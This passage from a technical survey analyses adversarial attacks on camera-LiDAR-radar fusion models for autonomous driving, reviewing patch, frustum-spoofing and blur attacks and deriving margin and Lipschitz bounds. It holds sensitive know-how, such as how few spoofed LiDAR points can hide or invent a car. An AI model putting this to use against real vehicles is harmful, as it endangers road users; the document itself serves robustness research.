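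The attacker didn't need to know how the model combined its inputs in the kitchen video experiments. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier for one input on top of a pretrained feature extractor, computed the perturbation on that classifier, and gave the fusion model the perturbed input with the two clean ones. Accuracy on actions was at most 0.5%. This is a gray-box attack because it requires access to a feature extractor. That assumption isn't demanding, since many developers start from publicly available extractors.

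They also found that, under the same attack, their fusion models were not significantly better than single-input models on KITTI or the kitchen videos. They give no figures for this, but the fusion models scored only between 0 and 15, so a single-input model could hardly have scored much lower.

One of their side experiments gave a different result. A model received between two and five frames of the same video, and the attacker could change only one. When the model processed the frames separately and averaged the outputs, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 46.9% with two frames, but only from 73.5% to 67.0% with five. So clean inputs can outweigh an attacked one, at least when there are several of them and they are nearly interchangeable. Frames of one video are far more interchangeable than data from a camera, a LiDAR and a radar.

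### Fusion models that beat single-sensor models

Wang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They built four detectors from YOLOv4, an image detector, and trained them on driving scenes from the Waymo dataset. On clean data, the camera-only detector had an mAP of 0.322, the LiDAR-only detector 0.238, the early-fusion model 0.361, and the model that joins features later 0.350. They then ran PGD on the image or the LiDAR points, across the whole input or only inside the boxes around cars.

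Under all four attacks, the fusion models did better than the single-sensor detector facing the same attack. Early fusion had its clearest advantage when the attacker could change the whole image. Both fusion models did much better than the LiDAR-only detector when the attacker moved LiDAR points.

The LiDAR result is the less impressive of the two. A fusion model with perturbed LiDAR still has a clean image, and the camera-only detector scores 0.322 from a clean image alone. The LiDAR-only detector scores just 0.238 before any attack, so it is easy to beat once attacked. It would be more useful to know how strong a LiDAR attack must be to push the fusion model below 0.322, and how strong a camera attack must be to push it below 0.238. Wang and colleagues plot robustness against attack strength, but discuss only the comparison with the detector that uses only the attacked sensor.

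They repeated the experiments on KITTI and found one of the flat curves described above. LiDAR attacks hardly affected the early-fusion model, and they suspected that it made little use of LiDAR. Its clean mAP was still higher than the camera-only detector's, 0.478 against 0.441, so it probably didn't ignore LiDAR altogether.

They also found that the fusion detector AVOD was very vulnerable to attacks through either the camera or LiDAR. AVOD has no obvious single-sensor counterpart, so they could not tell whether fusion had made it more or less vulnerable.

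### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues mainly compared an attacked fusion model with a model that never had the attacked input, while Wang and colleagues mainly compared one with a single-sensor model under the same attack. A fusion model can fail the first comparison and pass the second, as in the example with APs of 70, 60, 40 and 10.

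That does not explain everything, because the first study also found no significant advantage over single-input models. The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Three-input KITTI detector | YOLOv4 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs during an attack | Two | One |
| Training | One network per input first, then the fusion layer | All parts together |
| Camera limit | 16/256 of the range | A range of limits, with 2 levels of 255 for adversarial training |
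| LiDAR attack | Changes the depth map directly | Moves points, from which the model computes a depth map |
| Loss the attacker raises | Full detection loss | Position and size of boxes |

The dataset is unlikely to be the main cause, since Wang and colleagues drew mostly the same conclusions on KITTI as on Waymo. The number of clean inputs is also unlikely to be the main cause, because the model with two clean inputs did worse than the models with one.

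Attack strength probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A limit of 16/256 is about eight times the 2 levels that Wang and colleagues used in adversarial training, and they note that all their models do very badly under full-image attacks with a large limit. If so, the two studies may agree about strong camera attacks and differ only because one also tested weak ones. The gap is wider for LiDAR, where the limit was 5 m on an 80 m depth scale, compared with 0.3 m for Wang and colleagues.

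Training may also matter. In the KITTI detector, each input had a network that detected cars well on its own, with average precision between 87.0 and 92.9, before fusion-layer training began, so each input could strongly influence the result. Wang and colleagues trained their Waymo models from scratch because they worried that networks pretrained on images would rely too much on the camera and too little on LiDAR. Their LiDAR input was also much weaker than their camera input, so joint training may have given it less influence.

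The two studies contradict each other on which stage of fusion is more robust. Early fusion was more robust than later fusion in the YOLOv4 models, mainly against full-image attacks, but Yang and colleagues found the reverse. With five video frames, a model that joined them at the input fell from 70.9% to 22.5% under attack, while the averaging model still scored 67.0%. On film reviews with attacked audio, an early-fusion transformer scored 15.9% and a later-fusion model scored 56.9%. These comparisons involve different tasks and networks, so they don't support a general rule.

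Neither study varied attack strength, training and architecture one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown. Attacking the YOLOv4 models at 16 levels through their full detection loss, and the KITTI detector at 2 levels, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Camera attacks on detectors that rely on LiDAR

In 3D detection, the camera usually contributes less than LiDAR. *Fusion is Not Enough* (ICLR 2024) collects published scores that show this. On nuScenes, the detector BEVFusion-PKU has an mAP of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with the camera alone. The researchers also corrupted randomly chosen pixels or LiDAR points in fusion models, and losing LiDAR information did more harm. A tester relying on random faults would have concluded that the camera hardly needed protecting.

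They then attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone, with full knowledge of each model. They let the attacker change pixels freely, but only within a patch, a limited area of the image. The effect of a patch depends on where it lies, so they first searched for the sensitive areas. Trying every position separately would take far too long. Instead, they optimised a perturbation $p$ and a mask $M$ together:

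$$\min_{p,\,M}\; \mathrm{mean}\big(s(x', l)^2\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{mean}\big(M^2\big), \qquad x' = x\odot(1-M) + p\odot M.$$

Here $x$ is the set of camera images, $l$ the clean LiDAR input and $s$ the confidence scores of the detected objects. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each small cell of the image. At 0 the cell keeps its original content, and at 1 the perturbation replaces it. The first term falls as the confidence scores drop, and the second falls as the mask values shrink, so a cell keeps a high mask value only if changing it lowers the first term by enough to outweigh the increase in the second. With $\lambda = 1$, for example, a cell that adds 0.01 to the second term keeps a high value if it lowers the first by 0.05, but its value shrinks if it lowers the first by only 0.002.

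The finished mask shows where the model is sensitive. The researchers called a model object-sensitive if the mask's average value on objects was more than three times its average on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise. Four of the six detectors were object-sensitive. The other two, both BEVFusion models, were globally sensitive, so an attacker could exploit even the road surface.

The attacks confirmed this. The researchers placed one patch on the road and measured mAP for all objects in the scene, then placed another on a vehicle ahead and measured that vehicle's detection score.

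| Detector | mAP, patch on the road | Target's score, patch on the target |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

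The drop from 0.824 to 0.353 in the paper's abstract is for a single detector, and the road patch had almost no effect on four of the six detectors. The patch on the target worked against all six. The average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, and the evaluation counts only detections scoring at least 0.3, so the vehicle usually disappeared from the output even though the LiDAR still recorded it normally. Other objects were almost unaffected.

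BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, is the single-sensor comparison. Its score for the target fell by 90%, compared with an average of 79% for the fusion models, so clean LiDAR limited the drop, but not enough to keep the vehicle detected. TransFusion's score fell by 89%, nearly as much as BEVFormer's.

When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a different image network that works mainly on local detail, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. Two middle-fusion models can therefore have quite different weak spots depending on their image networks, which are separate from the fusion step.

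The tests covered six detectors but few scenes. The road test used one scene with a stationary vehicle, and the other test used one target vehicle in one clip. In both, the researchers computed the patch from the first half of the frames and tested it on the second half, which assumes that the attacker has already recorded the place or the target. The road patch also lost its effect with distance. Against BEVFusion-PKU, it cut mAP by 59% or more at 7 to 9 m but by less than 1% at 10 m. In a physical test, the researchers photographed three people beside a printed patch and inserted the photographs into existing nuScenes frames with the original LiDAR data, rather than driving a vehicle past the patch with both sensors running. The average detection score fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

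### LiDAR attacks with and without knowledge of the scene

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked only the LiDAR. Their attacker knows nothing about the model, cannot tamper with the camera, and can add up to 200 false returns to the LiDAR's point cloud, usually to make the model detect an object that isn't there.

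The first attack was naive spoofing, in which the attacker adds LiDAR points without regard to what the camera records. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion models, but often worked against LiDAR-only detectors at close range. In those three models, the clean camera data overrode the corrupted LiDAR data. The attack succeeded more often against the fourth, EPNet, but nearly 40% of EPNet's detections were false even without an attack. Some of the apparent successes may therefore have been ordinary false alarms, which is a reason to measure the false-alarm rate on clean data too.

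The second attack also requires knowing the approximate position of a real vehicle. A single camera cannot measure distance, so a car's box in the image could correspond to a car anywhere inside a long pyramid, or frustum, extending away from the lens. False points inside that pyramid are consistent with the image even if they lie well behind the real car, so the attack leaves the camera's readings unchanged.

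Hallyburton and colleagues simulated this frustum attack more than 75 million times on KITTI, against three LiDAR-only detectors and four fusion models. They could create a false object for nearly 100% of target vehicles 15 to 40 m away on every detector. They could also make about half of the target vehicles at 35 m disappear on every detector except EPNet. In one case, a car 25 m away had 238 real points, but the fusion model placed it at the 20 false points instead.

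The figure of nearly 100% counts a target as attackable if at least one of the many tested combinations of point number and distance worked. A real attacker, who cannot try thousands of combinations on the same frame and keep the best, would succeed less often. The figure therefore shows how widespread the weakness is but is a poor guide to the odds of a single attempt. The attack didn't need many points, though. The smallest number that worked averaged fewer than 20 for nearly all the detectors.

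The study ran the same attacks against both kinds of detector and found that fusion gave strong protection against naive spoofing but almost none against the frustum attack. AVOD was also among the models that resisted naive spoofing, but in a separate study Wang and colleagues found it very vulnerable when they moved its LiDAR points using gradients. A claim that fusion protects against LiDAR attacks therefore means little unless it states what the attacker knows.

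False objects in single frames may not matter if the vehicle's tracking software discards them. In one simulated case, the attacker added ten successive clusters of points over two seconds to imitate a car accelerating towards the vehicle. The detector reported eight of them, and the tracker accepted all eight despite a chi-squared test of the kind used against sensor attacks. The physical evidence is weaker because Hallyburton and colleagues showed that they could control the distance of the false points with real equipment only when both the equipment and the attacked LiDAR were standing still.

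### Blurred cameras and altered radar

Zhou and colleagues compared camera and radar attacks on five existing camera-radar models, distorting one sensor at a time on nuScenes. Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects. The other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate the distance of each pixel.

The eight camera distortions are three ordinary blurs (Gaussian, median and bilateral), four motion blurs (vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational) and the effect of an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar distortions give points the wrong depth, add ghost points or remove real ones. Each distortion came in three strengths. The attacked scores in the table below are the worst from any combination of distortion and strength. Detection scores are mAP, so lower is worse, and depth scores are the mean absolute error in metres, so higher is worse.

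| Model | Camera tests, clean | Camera tests, worst | Radar tests, clean | Radar tests, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN (mAP) | 0.473 | 0.353 | 0.575 | 0.530 |
| RADIANT (mAP) | 0.363 | 0.270 | 0.380 | 0.365 |
| RC-PDA (error) | 0.83 | 2.85 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | 2.04 | 10.79 | 2.04 | 2.31 |
| DORN (error) | 2.38 | 10.80 | 2.26 | 2.64 |

Camera distortions cut detection mAP by about a quarter and multiplied the models' depth error by 3.4 to 5.3. The worst radar distortion, a 200% error in radar depth, cut mAP by 4% and 8% and raised the models' depth error by 13% to 21%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, which depend mostly on the camera and filter out or give less weight to doubtful radar points.

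Moderate camera distortion often did nearly as much damage as the strongest distortion. The paper's example is vertical motion blur, which raised depth error by 251% at the lowest strength and about 391% at the higher ones. Those percentages match only the results for Cam&mmWave. At the lowest strength, DORN's error rose by 104% and RC-PDA's by 48%. The damage also depended on the type of blur. The strongest Gaussian blur doubled DORN's error, while the strongest rotational blur more than quadrupled it, so testing only Gaussian blur would have badly underestimated the problem.

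Detection scores level off under strong camera distortion. At full strength, seven of the eight distortions leave RADIANT's mAP at 0.270 to 0.272, and most leave CRN's close to 0.353. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera, while nuScenes vehicles have six. Once the front image is useless, distorting it further has no effect, and the other five cameras still contribute to the score. If so, the remaining mAP is not evidence that radar compensated for the damaged images, and distorting all six cameras could lower the score much more.

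The contrast between the two sensors is less certain than the table suggests. None of these distortions was optimised against the model, so they don't estimate the worst case. Adding 10% ghost points even raised mAP slightly in both detectors, from 0.380 to 0.386 in RADIANT and from 0.575 to 0.582 in CRN. The ghost points resemble naive LiDAR spoofing, which also looked nearly harmless to fusion models until Hallyburton and colleagues chose positions for the fake points with the camera's view in mind. It is an open question whether well-chosen radar points would have a similar effect.

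These camera distortions hurt these models more than these radar distortions did. The strengths of the two kinds of distortion have no common scale either, so the data cannot show that cameras are the weaker sensor in general.

Another problem is that the clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests for four of the five models. CRN's clean score is 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other. This gap of 0.102 is more than twice the largest radar effect on CRN and nearly as large as the largest camera effect. Zhou and colleagues do not explain it. Different versions of the model or different test data could cause such a gap, so each attacked score is best compared only with the clean score from the same set of tests. The camera tests for RC-PDA have two sets of results, with clean errors of 0.83 and 1.28. The table above uses the first set.

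The study includes no camera-only or radar-only models, so its results don't show whether radar reduced the effect of the camera attacks. Removing radar points gives a partial measure of how much the models rely on radar. With 70% of the points gone, CRN's mAP fell only from 0.575 to 0.559, and Cam&mmWave's error rose from 2.04 to 2.09 m. Such small losses suggest that these models get little from radar, which would explain their resistance to radar attacks. Retraining each model without radar would show how much radar contributes.

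## Why one sensor can be enough to change the output

An attack through one sensor succeeds when it lowers the correct answer's fused score by more than its lead, even if the other sensors are unaltered and still favour that answer. Whether this is possible depends on how the model combines the evidence and how far the attacker can change one sensor's contribution.

### The margin criterion

Consider a late-fusion model deciding whether a candidate object is a car. Each sensor has its own network, and $m_i$ is sensor $i$'s margin, its score for "car" minus its score for the rival answer. If the model adds the scores with fixed weights $w_i$, the fused margin is

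$$M = \sum_i w_i m_i,$$

and the output is "car" as long as $M$ is positive. Suppose an attacker lowers sensor $j$'s margin from $m_j$ to $m_j'$ and leaves the other sensors alone. The fused margin falls by $w_j(m_j - m_j')$, so the output changes when

$$w_j(m_j - m_j') > M, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad -w_j m_j' > \sum_{i \ne j} w_i m_i.$$

An attacker can change the output through one sensor if they can make it produce enough false evidence to outweigh the margin by which the other sensors favor the original answer. If there are several rival answers, the attacker needs to meet this condition for only one of them.

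Suppose a model averages camera, LiDAR and radar margins of +2, +3 and +1, which gives a fused margin of +2. The table shows what happens when an attacker forces one sensor's margin to −10, first with a plain average and then with a model that clips each margin to between −3 and +3 before averaging.

| Attacked sensor | Sum of the two clean margins | Plain average | Average of clipped margins |
|---|---|---|---|
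| Camera | 4 | −2.00 | +0.33 |
| LiDAR | 3 | −2.33 | 0 |
| Radar | 5 | −1.67 | +0.67 |

With the plain average, an attack on any one of the three sensors can make the model miss the car. The camera attack works once the camera's margin drops below −4. LiDAR's margin has to drop only below −3, because attacking LiDAR also removes the largest clean contribution.

### Limiting each sensor's influence

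Clipping stops the camera and radar attacks in this example, but the LiDAR attack still produces a tie. A tighter limit of ±2 prevents this tie, because the clean margins then count as 2, 2 and 1, and the worst single-sensor attack leaves a fused margin of +0.33. In general, an equally weighted model with limit $c$ withstands an attack on one sensor if the other sensors' clipped margins add up to more than $c$.

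The limit has to apply to each sensor before the model adds the scores. Converting the fused margin of −2 into a probability gives 12% for "car", which is still the wrong answer. Converting each sensor's margin first gives probabilities of 88%, 95% and 73%. If the attacker then drives the camera's probability almost to zero, the average is 56% and the output remains "car". Averaging offers little protection without such a limit. This may be why Yang and colleagues' KITTI model, which averaged three networks, failed under every single-sensor attack.

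A majority vote limits a single sensor's influence most strictly, because each sensor counts once no matter how confident it is. In the example, all three sensors vote for "car", so an attacker has to change two of the votes. This protection depends on the clean votes being correct. If each sensor's detector is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 97.2% of the time on clean data. Once an attacker controls one vote, both of the others must be right, which happens only 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a single clean sensor.

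Limiting each sensor's influence can also reduce accuracy on clean data, because it discards information about confidence. On a dark road, LiDAR might give a correct margin of +10 while the camera and radar slightly favor the wrong answer, at −2 each. The plain average is +2, which is correct. If margins are clipped to ±3, the average is −0.33, which is wrong, and a majority vote is wrong too.

### What two sensors can settle and what a third adds

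Suppose a model has only a camera and LiDAR, and the camera shows an empty road while LiDAR shows a car 50 m ahead. An attacker may have erased a real car from the image, or added points to the LiDAR scan of an empty road. Both attacks can produce the same pair of readings, so no rule that uses only those readings can distinguish them.

Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem for cameras and radar. They propose measuring disagreement about depth by dividing the difference between the two estimates by the sum of their uncertainties. If the camera's estimate is 50 m with an uncertainty of 5 m, and the radar's is 30 m with an uncertainty of 1 m, the result is 20/6, or about 3.3. That is a good reason to raise an alarm, but the value is the same whether the attacker moved the camera's estimate or the radar's. The sensor with the smaller uncertainty isn't necessarily right either, because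 its reported uncertainty can stay low during an attack.

With two sensors, the designer can choose which mistake an attack on one sensor can cause. If the vehicle reports a car whenever either sensor detects one, an attacker can make it report a nonexistent car by deceiving one sensor, but must deceive both to hide a real car. If the vehicle reports a car only when both sensors detect one, deceiving one sensor is enough to hide a real car but not to make the vehicle report a nonexistent one.

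When a system is described by known equations, control engineers call it observable if its state, such as the position and speed of a car, can be calculated from successive sensor readings. It is $k$-sparse observable if this remains true after removing any $k$ sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that, without noise, the exact state can be recovered despite $k$ attacked sensors if and only if the system is $2k$-sparse observable.

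Noticing an attack requires less redundancy than finding the culprit, as *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) points out. For one attacked sensor, the conditions are:

| Number of sensors | To detect the attack | To recover the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Each sensor must determine the state alone | Impossible |
| Three | Every pair must determine the state | Each sensor must determine the state alone |

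The factor of two comes from the attacker's ability to imitate a different state. If two states produce different readings on only two of three sensors, the attacker can change one of those two to match the other state. The readings then fit either state, with a different sensor as the attacked one in each case. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) derives the general limit that nobody can reliably reconstruct the state once half or more of the sensors are under attack. With two sensors, attacking one reaches that limit.

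A third sensor therefore helps only if it provides information about the quantity on which the other two disagree. Suppose LiDAR puts a car 50 m away, radar puts it 30 m away, and the camera measures only direction. The camera's reading is consistent with both distances, so it can't show which is correct. The frustum attack on LiDAR described earlier exploited this lack of distance information from the camera. A camera network that estimates distance from the car's apparent size could help decide between the two readings, provided its error is well below 20 m. No other sensor can check the camera's reading of brake lights, because only the camera records colour.

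Successive readings can create some overlap in what the sensors measure. A series of LiDAR distances gives a car's speed, which can be checked against the radar's Doppler measurement. Zhou and colleagues suggest a related method but did not test it. A model predicts the current scene from earlier ones, and the vehicle trusts whichever sensor fits the prediction better. The prediction may already be wrong if the attack began during those earlier scenes.

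The control results do not transfer directly to perception. They assume known equations linking the state to the readings. No such equations exist for a street image, so neural networks have to learn the overlap from data, as did the network that Yang and colleagues trained to identify the inconsistent sensor. Many of the control results also assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) describes this as realistic because taking over a sensor usually takes a non-negligible amount of time compared with the time scales of the system and the estimation algorithm.

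### How training decides which sensor dominates

When sensors overlap, a model can take the shared information from either of them. Training on clean data may not settle which one it uses. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, demonstrated this with a linear model of two sources. The target is

$$y = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3,$$

where only source 1 carries $z_1$, only source 2 carries $z_2$, and both carry $z_3$. For a camera and a LiDAR, $z_1$ might be colour, $z_2$ depth, and $z_3$ the evidence that an object is there at all. The fusion model predicts

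$$f = (\beta_1 z_1 + g_1 z_3) + (\beta_2 z_2 + g_2 z_3), \qquad g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3.$$

Every split of $\beta_3$ into $g_1$ and $g_2$ gives perfect predictions on clean data, but how much an attack can change the output depends heavily on the split. If the attacker can change each value in source 1 by up to $\epsilon$, the output changes by at most $\epsilon(|\beta_1| + |g_1|)$. The table uses $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 3$, $\beta_3 = 4$ and $\epsilon = 1$.

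| $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Attack on source 1 | Attack on source 2 | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Suppose $f$ is the score that decides between two classes and the clean margin is 4.5. Then only the third split withstands an attack on either source alone. It gives most of the shared weight to source 1, because source 2 already has more influence through its own information. An attack on both sources succeeds against every split.

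Rebalancing can't stop a sensor from strongly affecting the output if that sensor provides important information that no other sensor does. If $\beta_2$ were 6, an attack on source 2 would move the output by at least 6 even if the model took all the shared information from source 1.

Kim and Ghosh also examined training a model against disturbances to both sources at once. With random noise, this leads to the even split, which is the best protection against noise in a single source only if the two sources' own contributions are equally large. For adversarial attacks, they conclude that training against attacks on both sources protects just as well against single-source attacks, as long as the sources' own contributions are reasonably balanced. That argument has a gap, because a joint attack does the same damage at every split, as the last column of the table shows. Training against it therefore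 allows the third split but does not favor it over the first.

Kim and Ghosh's experiments with the camera-LiDAR detector AVOD show a similar imbalance in a deep network, though only under random noise. On KITTI cars of medium difficulty, AVOD's AP fell from 72.7 on clean data to 41.8 with noise in one sensor and about 64 with noise in the other. The noise had a standard deviation of 191 colour levels for the camera and 15 cm for LiDAR, and they acknowledge that equal noise levels are hard to define across sensors. Other levels could have reduced or even reversed the gap.

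Training can also make a deep network rely mainly on one sensor. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* describes how a network learns less from other modalities when one is sufficiently informative. The preferred modality gets a larger weight in the decision, while the others develop smaller margins and do less to keep the output from changing when someone attacks the preferred one. Because this preference depends on how well a modality separates the classes in the training data, and not on how easily an attacker can disturb it, the network may rely most on its most fragile input.

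### How large the perturbation must be

The margin criterion says how far an attacker must push a sensor's score, but the attacker controls only the sensor's readings. A Lipschitz constant connects the two. If $\tau_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of sensor $i$'s margin, a perturbation $\delta_i$ can change that margin by at most $\tau_i\|\delta_i\|$. To bring the fused margin $M$ down to zero, the attacker therefore needs

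$$\sum_i w_i \tau_i \|\delta_i\| \ge M.$$

If only sensor $j$ is under attack, this becomes

$$\|\delta_j\| \ge \frac{M}{w_j\tau_j}.$$

For a perturbation spread over several sensors, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2} \;\ge\; \frac{M}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i\tau_i)^2}}.$$

The modality-preference paper proved both bounds for a two-modality network that concatenates features and applies a linear classifier. In that network, a modality's weight is the size of the classifier's weights on its features. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the second bound to late fusion with weighted scores.

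The product $w_i\tau_i$ measures how much the fused margin can change per unit of perturbation to modality $i$. Suppose the fused margin is 2 and the products are 4 for audio and 1 for video, in a common unit. The model is safe against any audio perturbation smaller than 0.5 and any video perturbation smaller than 2. If both are perturbed, the guaranteed limit is 0.485, only 3% below the limit for audio alone. When one product is much larger than the rest, attacking the other modalities as well adds little under this kind of shared budget.

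Gong and colleagues conclude that larger margins for the individual modalities make the whole system more robust, but this is true only if the Lipschitz constants don't grow as well. For example, multiplying every score by 10 makes both the margins and the constants ten times larger, so the bound doesn't change. Their experiments don't show how much larger margins help against an attacker, because they used random noise and blanked-out text rather than perturbations chosen to cause errors.

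### How well the assumptions fit deep detectors

These bounds require a score that is a sum of separate contributions with fixed weights, as in simple late fusion. Some late-fusion models adjust the weights to each input, and Gong and colleagues applied their training method to several of them. Their proof uses the same weights before and after the attack, so it doesn't cover attacks that change the weights. If the model in the earlier example weighted each sensor by the size of its margin, forcing the camera's margin to −10 would also give the camera 10/14 of the total weight. The fused margin would be −6.4, compared with −2 for the plain average.

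Middle fusion fits this analysis less well, because the joining network can let one sensor's features change how it processes another's. The modality-preference paper extends its bound to this case by adding constants for the effect of each input on every modality's margin. The bound remains valid, but each modality's margin then depends on all the inputs, so it no longer describes that modality alone. When the researchers tested a transformer that mixes video and audio throughout, they used only the first of their method's two training steps, because the mixing went beyond their assumption.

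The Lipschitz constants are also hard to find. The researchers call this computationally demanding even for their classifiers, and a constant that is too high makes the guarantee too small to be useful. Many LiDAR detectors may have no finite constant, because they often sort points into grid cells, and moving a point by a millimetre across a cell boundary can change the features abruptly. The bounds also do not cover an attacker who adds or removes points, since that isn't a small shift of existing values.

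Finally, the bounds apply to a single classification decision, but a detector outputs many boxes. An attack can move a box 3 m sideways without changing its class.

For real detectors, the theory is more useful for explaining why one sensor dominates than for calculating a safe perturbation limit. The signs to look for are a large weight, a score that changes quickly with the input, and weak support from the other sensors.

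### Features without limits and pipelines with a gatekeeper

Li and colleagues argue that sensor fusion is weak at the stages that align features, project them into a shared view and make the final decision. Two common design choices at these stages can give one sensor too much influence over the output, even if training treats all sensors equally.

One reason an attack on a single sensor can change the output is that features often have no upper limit. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Suppose a camera feature normally lies between 0 and 5, and the next layer multiplies it by −0.2 when scoring "car". An attack that raises the feature from 5 to 50 lowers the score by 9, enough to outweigh a combined margin of 4 from LiDAR and radar. Limiting the image perturbation restricts how far the feature can rise, but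 a sensitive network can turn a small change in the image into a large change in the feature. Batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling features, does not prevent this because it uses fixed values from training at test time, so an extreme feature remains extreme.

The other is a pipeline in which one sensor proposes objects and another only refines them. Zhou and colleagues report that camera-radar detectors commonly generate candidate objects from the image first and then keep only the radar points that match a candidate. If an attacker removes a car from the image, the detector has no candidate to match with the radar returns from that car, so it discards them. Adding up margins doesn't describe this well, because even clear radar returns can't make up for the missing candidate.

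The same design protects against some radar attacks. A false radar point has little effect if the camera proposes no object there, and some models can rely on the camera when the radar data are poor. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason their radar distortions did so little damage. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the pipeline and keeping the rest of the model the same.

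Which sensor proposes objects depends on the detector. Kim and Ghosh list some detectors that propose objects mainly from LiDAR and others that use LiDAR to check the camera's proposals. AVOD draws its proposals from both. A tester therefore needs to know which sensors can propose objects and which can only modify or reject proposals. If only the camera can propose objects, hiding an object from the camera hides it from the whole system.

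### Usefulness on clean data and power to cause failure

A sensor's usefulness is how much worse the model does without it, but the harm an attacker can cause through that sensor depends on how far they can push its contribution in the wrong direction. In the example with margins of +2, +3 and +1, removing the radar raises the average margin from 2 to 2.5, so the model doesn't need the radar to detect this car. Yet forcing the radar's margin to −10 makes the model miss the car. Similarly, in the KITTI experiment of Yang and colleagues, the detector worked almost as well without the LiDAR depth map but failed almost completely when they attacked that map.

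The opposite can happen too. In the modality-preference paper, a model recognised 31 kinds of human action from video frames and sound.

| Modality | Clean accuracy | Accuracy without this modality | Accuracy when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames | 64.3% | 48.0% | 61.6% |
| Sound | 64.3% | 23.0% | 11.0% |

Removing the video frames lowered accuracy by 16.3 points, so they were clearly useful, but attacking them lowered it by only 2.7 points. Sound was more useful than the frames, and attacking it lowered accuracy more than attacking the frames did, and more than removing the sound entirely. An attack can do more harm than removal because it gives the model misleading evidence instead of only taking evidence away.

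The small drop from attacking video reflects the limit chosen for the attack as well as the model, so it does not show that video is safe. The attacks on video and sound both used PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1.0, but a change of that size need not mean the same thing for images as for sound. With a large enough limit, an attacker could blank out the frames, which should do about as much damage as removing them.

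## Splitting a shared budget: uniform, weighted and optimal

An attacker with one budget for a camera, a LiDAR and a radar has to choose how much of it to use on each. As long as the perturbations are small, the best choice depends only on how sensitive the model is to each sensor and on the shape of the budget.

### The loss gain as a sum over sensors

A small perturbation changes the loss by approximately

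$$L(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n) - L(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\approx\; \sum_i \nabla_{x_i}L\cdot\delta_i .$$

This is the linear approximation behind FGSM, written as a sum over sensors, where $\nabla_{x_i}L$ is the part of the gradient for sensor $i$. No term contains more than one sensor's perturbation, so the attacker can find the best perturbation for each sensor separately and then decide how large to make each one.

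The best perturbation for one sensor is the FGSM step under an ℓ∞ limit and the scaled gradient under an ℓ2 limit. For a sensor that delivers three values, with gradient entries of 3, −2 and 1 and a limit of 0.1, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by 0.6, or 0.1 times the sum of the absolute entries. The ℓ2 attack raises it by 0.37, or 0.1 times the gradient's length. In general, the largest rise is the limit times the dual norm of the gradient, written $\|\cdot\|_*$. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this with Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products.

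With $a_i = \|\delta_i\|/s_i$ as the scaled size of each perturbation and $s_i$ as the sensor's reference amount, the best achievable gain in loss is

$$\Delta L \;\approx\; \sum_i G_i\,a_i, \qquad G_i = s_i\,\|\nabla_{x_i}L\|_* .$$

$G_i$ is the sensitivity of sensor $i$, the gain per unit of budget spent on it. Zhang and colleagues derived the same sum for attacks on encoder features. Because they limit each perturbation to a fraction of the feature vector's norm, their $G_i$ is the size of the gradient times the size of the features.

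The first-order approximation worked well for small perturbations in one set of experiments. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues trained many copies of one small image network with different defences and attacked each with PGD, allowing changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 colour levels. The average gradient size predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method was used. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also warn that other terms may dominate for larger perturbations. The 16/256 limit in the KITTI experiments of Yang and colleagues is about 12 times theirs, so a first-order calculation deserves much less trust there.

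The earlier two-pixel toy case shows how badly the approximation can fail. If the pixels belonged to two different sensors, the first-order sum would predict that changing both by 2 levels lowers the margin by 6. The margin actually falls by only 1.2, because the two changes interact.

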